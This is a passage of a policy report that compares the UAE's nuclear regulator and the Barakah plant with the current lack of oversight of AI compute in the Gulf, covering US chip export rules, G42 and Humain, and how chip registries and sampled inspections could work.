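These answers addressed the charge that the plant was unsafe, but not Qatar's point about planning for a plume that could arrive the same day. The UAE did take part in a regional emergency plan of the Gulf Cooperation Council, to which Qatar also belongs, and the IAEA had praised its participation in 2015, before the two governments fell out. Al Kaabi was also deputy chairman of FANR's board when he vouched for its independence on the government's behalf.

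The two countries later restored relations. On the day of the drone strike, Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned the attack on the "sisterly" UAE in *Qatar Strongly Condemns Drone Attack on UAE Targeting Barakah Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). Qatar's technical point about the reactor is also weaker now that all four units at Barakah have been running commercially for more than two years.

### Reviews by invitation and a controlled press

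The UAE decides when to invite the IAEA and what it should examine. In 2017 the plant's managers agreed to a follow-up visit in about 18 to 24 months, but the team did not return until 2022, when two reactors were already running. The team found that Nawah had dealt with every issue. ENEC says it had planned to fix them before operations started, but the IAEA could not confirm this at the time. The IAEA (2022) also cautioned that such a mission does not replace an exhaustive assessment of a plant's safety.

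The reviewers and the people they review belong to a small profession. The IAEA appointed Raoul Awad to lead the 2015 emergency review, which criticised FANR's arrangements, and by 2018 he was FANR's deputy director general for operations. FANR gained someone who knew its weaknesses, but reviewers may word their criticism politely if they might later work for the host, or if its staff might later review their own country.

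Peer reviews are good at establishing what a visitor can check in a week or two, such as whether regulations exist, whether two emergency plans agree, and whether staff understand their jobs. They are much less likely to detect a minister pressuring the regulator or an inspector choosing to overlook a fault. The favourable reports on FANR therefore support the view that it is competent and organised, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a serious conflict with the government.

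The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives other governments a regular chance to question the UAE without needing an Emirati invitation. Every member has to report on its nuclear safety, normally every three years, and other members can question the report. The UAE presented its latest report in April 2026, according to Gulf News (*UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting*). Other governments still have to work mainly from what the UAE chooses to report.

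Outsiders would learn more from FANR's inspection findings, but the figures it publishes are mostly counts of activities. Al Bayan's account of the 2025 annual report gives the 36 inspections at Barakah and 15 emergency exercises, but not how many faults the inspectors found, how serious they were or how long the operator took to correct them. If the inspections found almost nothing, the plant might be very well run or the inspectors too lenient, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the number of inspections.

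Local journalists are unlikely to fill this gap. The UAE's press is not free to criticise the government, and much of its coverage of FANR is reprinted from the state news agency, WAM. Aletihad's *FANR board advances key regulatory priorities* (2026) and Dubai Eye 103.8's *FANR chief reviews operations at Barakah Nuclear Power Plant* both came from WAM.

In November 2026 Al Bayan published a WAM report about another IAEA mission, which had studied how FANR uses the lessons of Barakah's first five years of operation. The reviewers praised FANR's programme for collecting those lessons and the clear division of responsibilities among its staff. Alongside these good practices, and under a headline about the UAE's achievements, the article lists work on staff qualifications, on assessing how human performance affects safety, and on systems for analysing operating experience. These were probably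 areas where the reviewers wanted improvement.

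## Who oversees AI compute in the Gulf today

American companies are shipping advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where state-backed firms are building very large data centres. As with nuclear technology, the suppliers want to know where their exports end up. Neither country appears to have a regulator responsible for counting the chips and inspecting the data centres, or to have announced plans for one. This conclusion is tentative for the UAE, because a federal AI authority created in June 2026 has a broad mandate that might come to include chips. For now, most checks come from US export rules and the companies' own controls.

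### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw, and 5 gigawatts is almost as much as Barakah's four reactors can supply.

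The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. G42 is working on the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* also gives 200 megawatts, but the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500.

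It is not clear whether any of this capacity is running yet. In June the first phase was due to open before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 17 November a press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". Al Otaiba confirmed in May that the UAE had received its first batch of chips from Nvidia.

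The war has changed the plans for the rest. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources expected the later phases to become a network of sites across the country, some underground, instead of a single campus of 26 square kilometres, but G42 said work was progressing as planned. A network would be harder to oversee because inspectors would have to visit more buildings and track chips that move between them.

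### Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, launched in May 2025 and plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). So far it has announced much more than it has built. Its clearest working project uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (TradeArabia, 2026), published at the end of August, reports the companies' announcement that these systems were live and serving customers.

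In October Humain and Nvidia announced a further 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The plan involves about 27,000 chips. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that work was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2025 Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but Washington's approval that day covered only about 6 per cent of that number.

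The October plan gives a rough idea of how many chips an official register would have to cover. If 27,000 chips need 84 megawatts, each takes about 3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 64,000 chips and a full 5-gigawatt campus about 1.6 million. These counts would be lower if each chip drew more power.

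### Which companies can receive chips

The US government decides who in the Gulf can receive the most advanced American chips. At first, it was more willing to trust American companies. In October 2025 it approved exports to the UAE for firms such as Oracle but not for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the statement does not specify.

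The UAE's position improved sharply on 10 July 2026. A rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows three groups to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

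Anyone else still needs a licence but can ask to join the list. The US commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on a request, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. G42 and Core42 lose their places on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. Under the rule, they are expected to become American companies by then or apply again.

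This list is the closest thing to a public register of who may hold advanced chips in the UAE, and it is part of an American regulation. It includes no addresses for G42 or Core42 and no chip quantities for anyone.

Under the July rule, American officials also no longer examine the buyer and the intended use before each shipment to a company on the list, as they can when a licence is required. The rule does not repeat the reporting requirements of November 2025, so it is unclear whether those requirements apply to the chips G42 has bought without a licence.

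Other American restrictions still apply to companies on the list. The most relevant took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with customers who rent chips over the internet. A Chinese company can use a data centre in Abu Dhabi without moving any chips, so even an accurate count of the chips there would not reveal it. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

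The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. One H100, an older Nvidia chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that work as a unit count together towards the limit. Those already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

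The November rule also restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including a group considered a concern for missile technology. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have long been in that group, but the UAE left it in July. Humain therefore probably still needs individual licences, while G42 can buy freely until April.

Congress may tighten the rules further. Hancock reported that senior members of both parties want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One candidate is the Chip Security Act. The version introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to have a means of verifying their location.

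### AI policy and trade controls in the UAE

The UAE divides responsibility for AI between the federal government and Abu Dhabi, as it did for nuclear power. The federal UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence proposes policies and oversees the use of AI in government departments and schools, according to the UAE Government's *Artificial intelligence in government policies*.

The new federal authority has a wider task. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), it combines the government's AI office, the telecoms regulator's digital government arm, and a data office that never became fully operational. The firm sees the merger as an attempt to settle questions about jurisdiction and enforcement that the old division left open. The authority would be a natural place for a compute registry if the government wanted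 one. But its known tasks centre on national AI and data policy, and it may not have inspectors who can enter a data centre and check serial numbers.

Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council develops and carries out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. It probably has more influence over the campus than the federal bodies do. It also has a direct interest in the industry's growth, because its job includes promoting investment.

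Three bodies control trade in sensitive goods in the UAE. FANR issues permits for nuclear items, the Ministry of Defence for military items, and the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation for other sensitive goods, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. The permit rules also apply in the free zones.

The executive office is therefore the UAE body whose remit comes closest to covering smuggled chips. The law behind its permits, published on the government portal UAE Legislation, covers imports, exports, transit, transfers between ships and brokering. But it concerns weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, and it applies only to goods on an official schedule. The Cabinet adopted the current schedule in *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025*. An AI chip needs a permit under this law only if its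 specifications match an entry on the schedule.

Even a chip that matched would get limited oversight. A trade permit records that goods crossed the border, and officials can use it to stop an illegal shipment. It does not require the buyer to show a year later that the chips are still in the same building, or to say who has been using them.

It is harder to say who protects and licenses data centres. Reuters' sources said officials were planning air defences, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete for the AI sites, but did not name the agency in charge. The telecoms regulator is also involved, having joined G42, Core42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, in the Emirati delegation to a June summit on AI supply chains, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). A data centre must presumably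 meet ordinary building, electricity and telecoms rules, but none of these gives a regulator an obvious reason to count chips.

So no UAE body appears to have a legal duty to count advanced chips, inspect the places that hold them or report on them to anyone abroad. The UAE government can still ask G42 for this information informally, and it would probably get an answer because G42's leaders are close to the government, but outsiders would have no way to check that answer.

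### What the companies report

The UAE has promised the United States that Emirati organisations holding regulated American technology will protect it and accept regular audits. Al Otaiba called this a "Regulated Technology Environment". G42 developed its version with guidance from both governments, and says it restricts physical and remote access, screens staff, keeps continuous logs and separates the regulated chips from other equipment. By April 2026 the US State Department was calling it "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

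In February 2026 G42 announced that it also intended to build a "common operating picture", which would give American officials a continuous view of its chips. The system would verify where each chip is and who controls it. It would also use cryptography to track the chips' work down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model processes. The system could therefore be more useful than an inventory, since it is meant to detect unauthorised customers as well as missing chips.

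The plan is also voluntary. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, stressed this when he praised the plan before a House committee. G42 could presumably change or end it without breaking any Emirati law, although the company would risk losing its supply of chips.

The system may not be working yet. In April the State Department said G42 and its partners were "exploring" it, and the UAE Embassy now calls it a pilot, though it describes the system's features as if they were already in use. Another weakness is that G42 would run the system that reports on it, so American officials would need some way to confirm the data is complete, such as surprise visits or a comparison with Nvidia's delivery records.

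The American cloud companies have their own controls over customers and staff, and good reason to enforce them because they could lose their export privileges. Microsoft also has some oversight of G42. When it invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, the two signed a binding agreement on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 uses its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. As a shareholder with a seat on G42's board, Microsoft isn't a disinterested auditor.

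| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 export approvals | G42 and Humain | US Commerce Department | The limit on chips and the existence of conditions |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Approved UAE organisations | Auditors | A general description |
| G42's agreement with Microsoft | G42 | Microsoft | The subjects it covers |
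| Common operating picture | G42 | US officials | The intended design |

The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop sensitive goods from being diverted. One officer can investigate a suspicious shipment but could not routinely check tens of thousands of chips. The US and UAE governments do not publish a count of the chips delivered or a summary of audit findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the controls have ever detected a violation.

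### Companies close to the rulers

A national regulator would have to oversee some of the most powerful people in the country. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42 and chairs its board. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala owns part of G42, as do Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

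Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, also chairs the Abu Dhabi council that makes AI policy. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, is a member, according to Economy Middle East's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Both men therefore help set the emirate's policy on AI infrastructure while their company builds the largest piece of that infrastructure.

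The same council announced MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MGX is not on the American list of approved recipients, but the July rule provides for favourable treatment of export licences that involve it. State-linked companies therefore build data centres, invest in them and buy the computing power. Government agencies are intended customers too, since Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE could connect every one of them to the most advanced AI models.

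Barakah's regulator, FANR, also oversees a state-owned company, ENEC, but the two at least have separate boards and separate laws. In AI, the policymaker and the leading company, G42, share a chairman, who is the president's brother. An official who wanted to fine G42 or shut part of a data centre would be acting against him and would need very strong legal protection.

Saudi Arabia has a similar problem. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund. Humain is preparing for a possible public share sale but has set no timetable, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A listing would probably force it to publish more about its finances and main risks, but not necessarily where its chips are.

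Saudi Arabia has several bodies that could oversee Humain. The Saudi Data and AI Authority leads on AI policy, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates cloud services and data centres, and the National Cybersecurity Authority sets security rules. None of these roles obviously includes keeping a national count of advanced chips. The only reporting duty known to apply to Humain's chips is a condition of its American approval.

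There is less to report for Qatar. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, it joined Bahrain and the UAE in signing a statement at the June summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. G42 has offered its monitoring system as a model for the initiative's members, but signing the statement does not commit Qatar to adopt it.

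American oversight has its own conflicts of interest. The US government wants to sell chips, and the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States. Democrats in Congress have also questioned a deal in which a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that the two were connected, and nobody has found improper conduct. A document on the Senate Banking Committee's website criticises G42's past business with Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 removed Huawei's equipment as part of the Microsoft deal, and Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had cut its Chinese ties.

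G42's ownership may soon change because of the April deadline. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarised. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks. A sale would give American owners, and through them the US government, more influence over the chips. The UAE would still lack a regulator, and Emirati officials might find it harder to inspect a company whose owners answered mainly to Washington.

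## What the nuclear case can and cannot teach about overseeing AI compute

A Gulf government that wanted to regulate AI compute could use FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, as a local model. FANR began with almost no domestic expertise, oversaw a state-owned company and had to satisfy foreign suppliers. A compute regulator would face the same problems. Many researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology, but mostly with bombs, arms treaties and the IAEA. None appears to have compared a compute regulator with FANR, so the comparisons here are inferences from FANR's record, except where a source is cited.

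### The argument over nuclear models for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A fairly new group of these works covers domestic safety regulation, the kind FANR does, and Hatz found them quite optimistic about adapting proven methods. Hatz also argued that the comparison is useful even where it doesn't hold, because it helps identify which successful nuclear policies would fail for AI.

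Supporters of the comparison point out that training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors had already managed. But governments would first need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its users' secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could strengthen quickly when the political will appeared.

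The nuclear record partly supports this. No country is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker also found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a full safeguards agreement. But inspectors working under the basic agreements repeatedly missed secret plants, and the Additional Protocol has rarely been tested in practice.

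AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for rejecting the nuclear model. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers move chips and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. And extra computing power improves a country's position gradually, without the sudden change that a single bomb brings.

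The point about control is weaker for the Gulf than for the world. A global system would have to include China, which makes its own chips, whereas the UAE and Saudi Arabia import their advanced chips, mostly from American companies that know what they have delivered. The point about degrees is harder to answer, because a regulator has to decide how many missing chips matter.

Other critics doubt that inspectors could measure how dangerous an AI system is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no test for harmful behaviour that all AI experts would accept. A compute regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by tracking hardware, but would learn little about whether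 the models on it were dangerous.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) credits the IAEA with extraordinary success but rejects it as a model for AI. Many sceptics add that governments accepted nuclear controls because of Hiroshima, and that AI has had no comparable disaster. That history is too simple, according to a historical essay from KHK RWTH Aachen, a German research centre. The UAE's case supports the essay, since the country accepted strict controls in 2009 largely because it wanted to buy reactors.

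The main practical differences between Barakah and the Gulf's data centres are these:

| | Barakah | AI compute in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One site with one operator | Many sites, owners and customers |
| Supply | Each reactor needs fuel about every 18 months | Chips keep working after delivery |
| Misuse | Someone has to move nuclear material | A customer abroad can misuse chips without moving them |
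| International inspectors | The IAEA | None |
| Time available | Over ten years from FANR's founding to the first operating licence | About two years to build a data centre |

### A law before most of the chips arrive

The UAE passed its nuclear law almost three years before construction began at Barakah. A compute law would already be late, because G42 has received chips and the first phase of its campus is due this year. Two contributors to Just Security, a law and policy journal, estimated that before the war the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre. At that pace, a company could have built five of them one after another between FANR's founding and the first operating licence it issued.

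The UAE could still pass a law before most of the planned capacity is built, since only the first of the Abu Dhabi campus's 5 gigawatts is under way. The law would need to set the number of chips above which an owner must have a licence, and require owners to register each chip and report when they move, sell or scrap it. It should apply to free zones, government bodies and state-owned companies, and let inspectors enter without notice. FANR's law contains equivalents of nearly all these provisions, so the drafters could start from an Emirati text.

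FANR had trouble registering radiation sources already in use because it had to rely on owners to come forward. Chips should be easier to register, since American manufacturers and exporters know where they sent them. A regulator could ask these companies for their delivery records and contact any owner who had not registered.

A compute regulator could also start small. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the UAE designed FANR to mature alongside the nuclear programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, but that changes took years longer when national legislatures had to ratify them. A compute law should therefore let the regulator extend its own rules, as the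 UAE's nuclear law does.

The shorter timetable would make it harder for the regulator to refuse a licence. Unit 1 at Barakah waited 23 months for its operating licence after construction was complete, but can still run for 60 years. AI chips that sat idle for 23 months would lose much of their value as newer ones appeared. A company with a finished data centre would therefore press hard for approval, and the regulator would need its inspectors and procedures ready before the chips arrived.

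### What a compute renunciation could mean

In 2009 the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which the Washington Institute calls a crucial prerequisite for the country's access to American nuclear equipment. The terms were in a published agreement, so anyone could see what each side had promised.

The chip deals are much less clear. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted in 2025 that the US government had not disclosed crucial terms and might not have settled them. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reported that the framework allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. In return, the UAE promised to match its domestic investment in AI infrastructure with investment in the United States.

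When Washington relaxed its chip export rules in July 2026, it gave mainly military reasons. BIS, the US export control bureau, cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for a recent American operation. In the Federal Register rule, BIS also praised Emirati trade controls, but it did not require the UAE to renounce any use of the chips. The UAE has promised to protect American technology, which is a weaker commitment than giving up a specific activity.

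A compute renunciation could take several forms:

- **Making advanced chips.** This is the closest parallel to enrichment, because the country would give up producing the controlled ingredient. Like the 2009 promise, it would cost the UAE little, since it has no advanced chip factory. It would not stop anyone from misusing imported chips.
- **Sending chips abroad without the supplier's consent.** The 2009 agreement has a similar rule for nuclear material and equipment. Inspectors could check it by counting.
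- **Renting large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed countries.** American rules now restrict exporters that knowingly supply such data centres. An Emirati law would bind the data centres directly, and would still apply if Washington changed its mind.
- **Training models above an agreed size.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban large training runs. It would also require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

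A promise about re-exports and customers seems the most realistic for the Gulf, because it addresses the supplier's main worry and lets the data centres do ordinary business. The United States would be unlikely to ask Abu Dhabi to ban training runs that American companies can do at home, particularly when some of those companies will use the campus.

Any promise about how AI chips are used would be harder to check than the ban on enrichment. An enrichment plant contains equipment that a power station doesn't need, but an operator can use the same AI chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a prohibited model the next. The draft treaty suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that they can run existing models but not train large new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites evidence that this limit may stop working, because developers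 can now spread large training runs over connections with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

A chip supplier would also have less power to punish a breach than a nuclear supplier does. Barakah needs new fuel, so its suppliers can pressure the UAE for as long as the plant runs. If Washington cut off chip exports, G42 could keep using the chips it had. It would lose newer chips, spare parts and technical support. That would hurt a company trying to stay competitive, but it might not stop a customer who needed the chips for only a few months.

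Engineers have proposed chips that stop working when their usage allowance runs out, unless someone renews it. The chips' operators would depend on renewals as a reactor's operator depends on fuel deliveries. Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and expects importing countries to resist them as a threat to their sovereignty. The IAEA has no equivalent power to switch off a reactor remotely. The UAE would have particular reason to object to off-switches if its government agencies came to rely on the campus.

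Some American programmes and proposals make access depend on behaviour instead of requiring a country to give something up permanently. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes an existing US programme that approves data centre operators in advance if they accept strict compliance measures. The New Lines Institute proposes two levels of regulation for the UAE, depending on how often companies divert chips and when. This would give the UAE a reason to police its own companies, but only if somebody could detect the diversions.

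A renunciation would also be hard to sustain if neighbouring countries got chips without making one. The NUS Middle East Institute's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* argues that Washington may have accepted a dangerous precedent on enrichment to keep Saudi Arabia close. The same reasoning could lead Washington to sell chips on easier terms. The UAE would therefore probably want an equal-terms clause like the one it obtained in 2009, preferably with a deadline for consultations.

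### Chip accounts without an IAEA

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA's system centres on accounts of nuclear material, while individual states run export controls. Washington controls chip exports to the Gulf, but the region has no national accounts of chips and no international inspectorate for them.

The accounts would be fairly easy to set up. Owners would record each chip's serial number and location and report every change, and the regulator would compare the reports with exporters' delivery records. According to Ansari, physical inspection is usable now, and a chip registry is achievable in the near term without basic research.

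FANR's work with small licence holders is a better guide to overseeing AI compute than its work at Barakah. A compute regulator could rank data centres for inspection much as FANR ranks small holders of nuclear material.

Baker outlined how inspections might work. Inspectors would choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. They would also search rooms that supposedly held no chips, and watch the exits to stop anyone moving chips out ahead of the search. Cameras could monitor the site between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes joint monitoring of entrances as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras that inspectors could share.

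But the regulator would have no equivalent of the IAEA to check its figures. The 2009 nuclear agreement lets the United States send its own inspectors if IAEA safeguards lapse, and a chip agreement could give it a similar right from the start. Other countries might not trust its findings, though, because the United States also sells the chips and has commercial and military interests in the UAE.

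The UAE might refuse to let foreign officials near servers that hold government data. Baker's nuclear examples suggest that the two sides could resolve this problem. Countries have let inspectors into buildings containing centrifuges with secret designs, and American and Russian inspectors have counted objects on each other's missiles while covers hid the objects' shape.

Finding undeclared chips would be much harder, because chips leave no traces like the particles that IAEA inspectors look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what outsiders could see instead. A site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. Small sites might be even harder to notice in the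 Gulf, where most large buildings need powerful air conditioning.

The same paper reports that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Their survey of large, visible data centres located only 15 per cent. An ownership list is therefore a useful start, but a regulator would still have to find out where the chips are.

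*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's combination of inspections, cameras and satellite images a vital model, and credits it with uncovering Iran's secret facilities. Baker gives more of the credit to national intelligence agencies, whose tips led the IAEA to secret sites in Iran, North Korea and Syria. A compute regulator would probably also depend on outside tips about smuggling, even if its own register were accurate.

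### How many chips an inspector would have to check

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in May 2025 that diversion would be easy to stop because the hardware is so large. In a post reported by The National (2025), he wrote that it was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". The arithmetic supports his argument for large thefts.

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1,000 are missing. With N = 100,000 chips, d = 1,000 missing and β = 0.05 (the accepted chance of overlooking the theft), the sampling formula used earlier for fuel assemblies gives:

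n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1000)) ≈ 299.1

Inspectors would have to check about 300 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The fuel pool required checks on 165 of its 241 assemblies because a diverter needed to take only two.

If each check took 15 minutes, two inspectors could finish a round of 300 in about a week. Baker assumed, very cautiously, that examining one chip might put 100 out of use for a day. Even then, one round would reduce the site's computing for the year by less than 0.1 per cent. A quarterly count, matching the frequency of FANR's safeguards inspections at Barakah, would need 1,200 checks a year.

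The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips stolen rather than the size of the site. A full 5-gigawatt campus might hold 1.6 million chips. Inspectors would need about 4,800 checks to detect the loss of 1,000 chips, but only about 300 to detect the loss of 1 per cent.

These figures assume that inspectors choose which chips to check, that they can tell a real chip from a substitute, and that the owner cannot show them the same chip twice. A company with several data centres could move chips from one to another between visits, so inspectors would have to visit the sites at the same time or monitor shipments between them.

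The figure of 1,000 is much harder to justify, because there is no agreed number of chips equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten compared several proposals and found large differences. The draft treaty on superintelligence would start monitoring at 16 H100s, while two other proposals would start licensing at computing speeds equal to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The proposed bans on training runs start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range.

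The choice has a large effect on the inspectors' workload:

| Missing chips that inspectors want to notice | Chips to check out of 100,000, for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17,100 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 30 |

One possible figure comes from the American rule of November 2026 on remote customers, which sets a limit equal to about 760 H100s. Inspectors would need about 390 checks to detect the loss of that many chips. The US government chose the limit for a different purpose, but a Gulf regulator could adopt it provisionally to avoid a long argument over the number.

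It would then have to revise the number regularly. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little, but each generation of chips is faster, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The register should therefore record each chip's performance as well as its serial number.

Sampling is also poor at catching small thefts. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives a general example in which each item has a 10 per cent chance of being checked. Checkers will almost certainly find at least one bad item if there are 50, but they have only a 10 per cent chance if there is just one. Someone who stole a few chips a month could escape notice for some time, although later counts would be more likely to reveal the theft as the missing chips added up.

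### Misuse that leaves every chip in place

Even if a regulator counted every chip, it would not detect misuse by customers who rent chips from abroad. For that, it would need to know who the customers are and roughly what they are doing.

Cloud companies already have some of the information. Ansari notes that their billing systems record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and that the companies also collect data on power and network traffic. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a large job among several companies so that each part looks small. A national regulator could combine records from every provider in the country, but not from those abroad.

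*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to sample use as well as location. Chips would store short fingerprints of the models they were training, and inspectors would examine some of them. The proportion of chips involved in a training run is:

H / (aTC)

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number each chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the total number of chips.

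The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training run reaches 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at full speed, so a 100-day run of that size would occupy about 1,170 chips, or 1.2 per cent of a stock of 100,000. Inspectors who sampled about 255 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one used in the run. They would need a larger sample if some of the chips used in the run had not stored a fingerprint.

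The arithmetic is encouraging, but chips do not yet keep records that an inspector could trust when the owner has reason to falsify them. Ansari lists proof of training among the tools that still need research. Ansari also cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. The chips already in the Gulf might never have proof of training or built-in meters.

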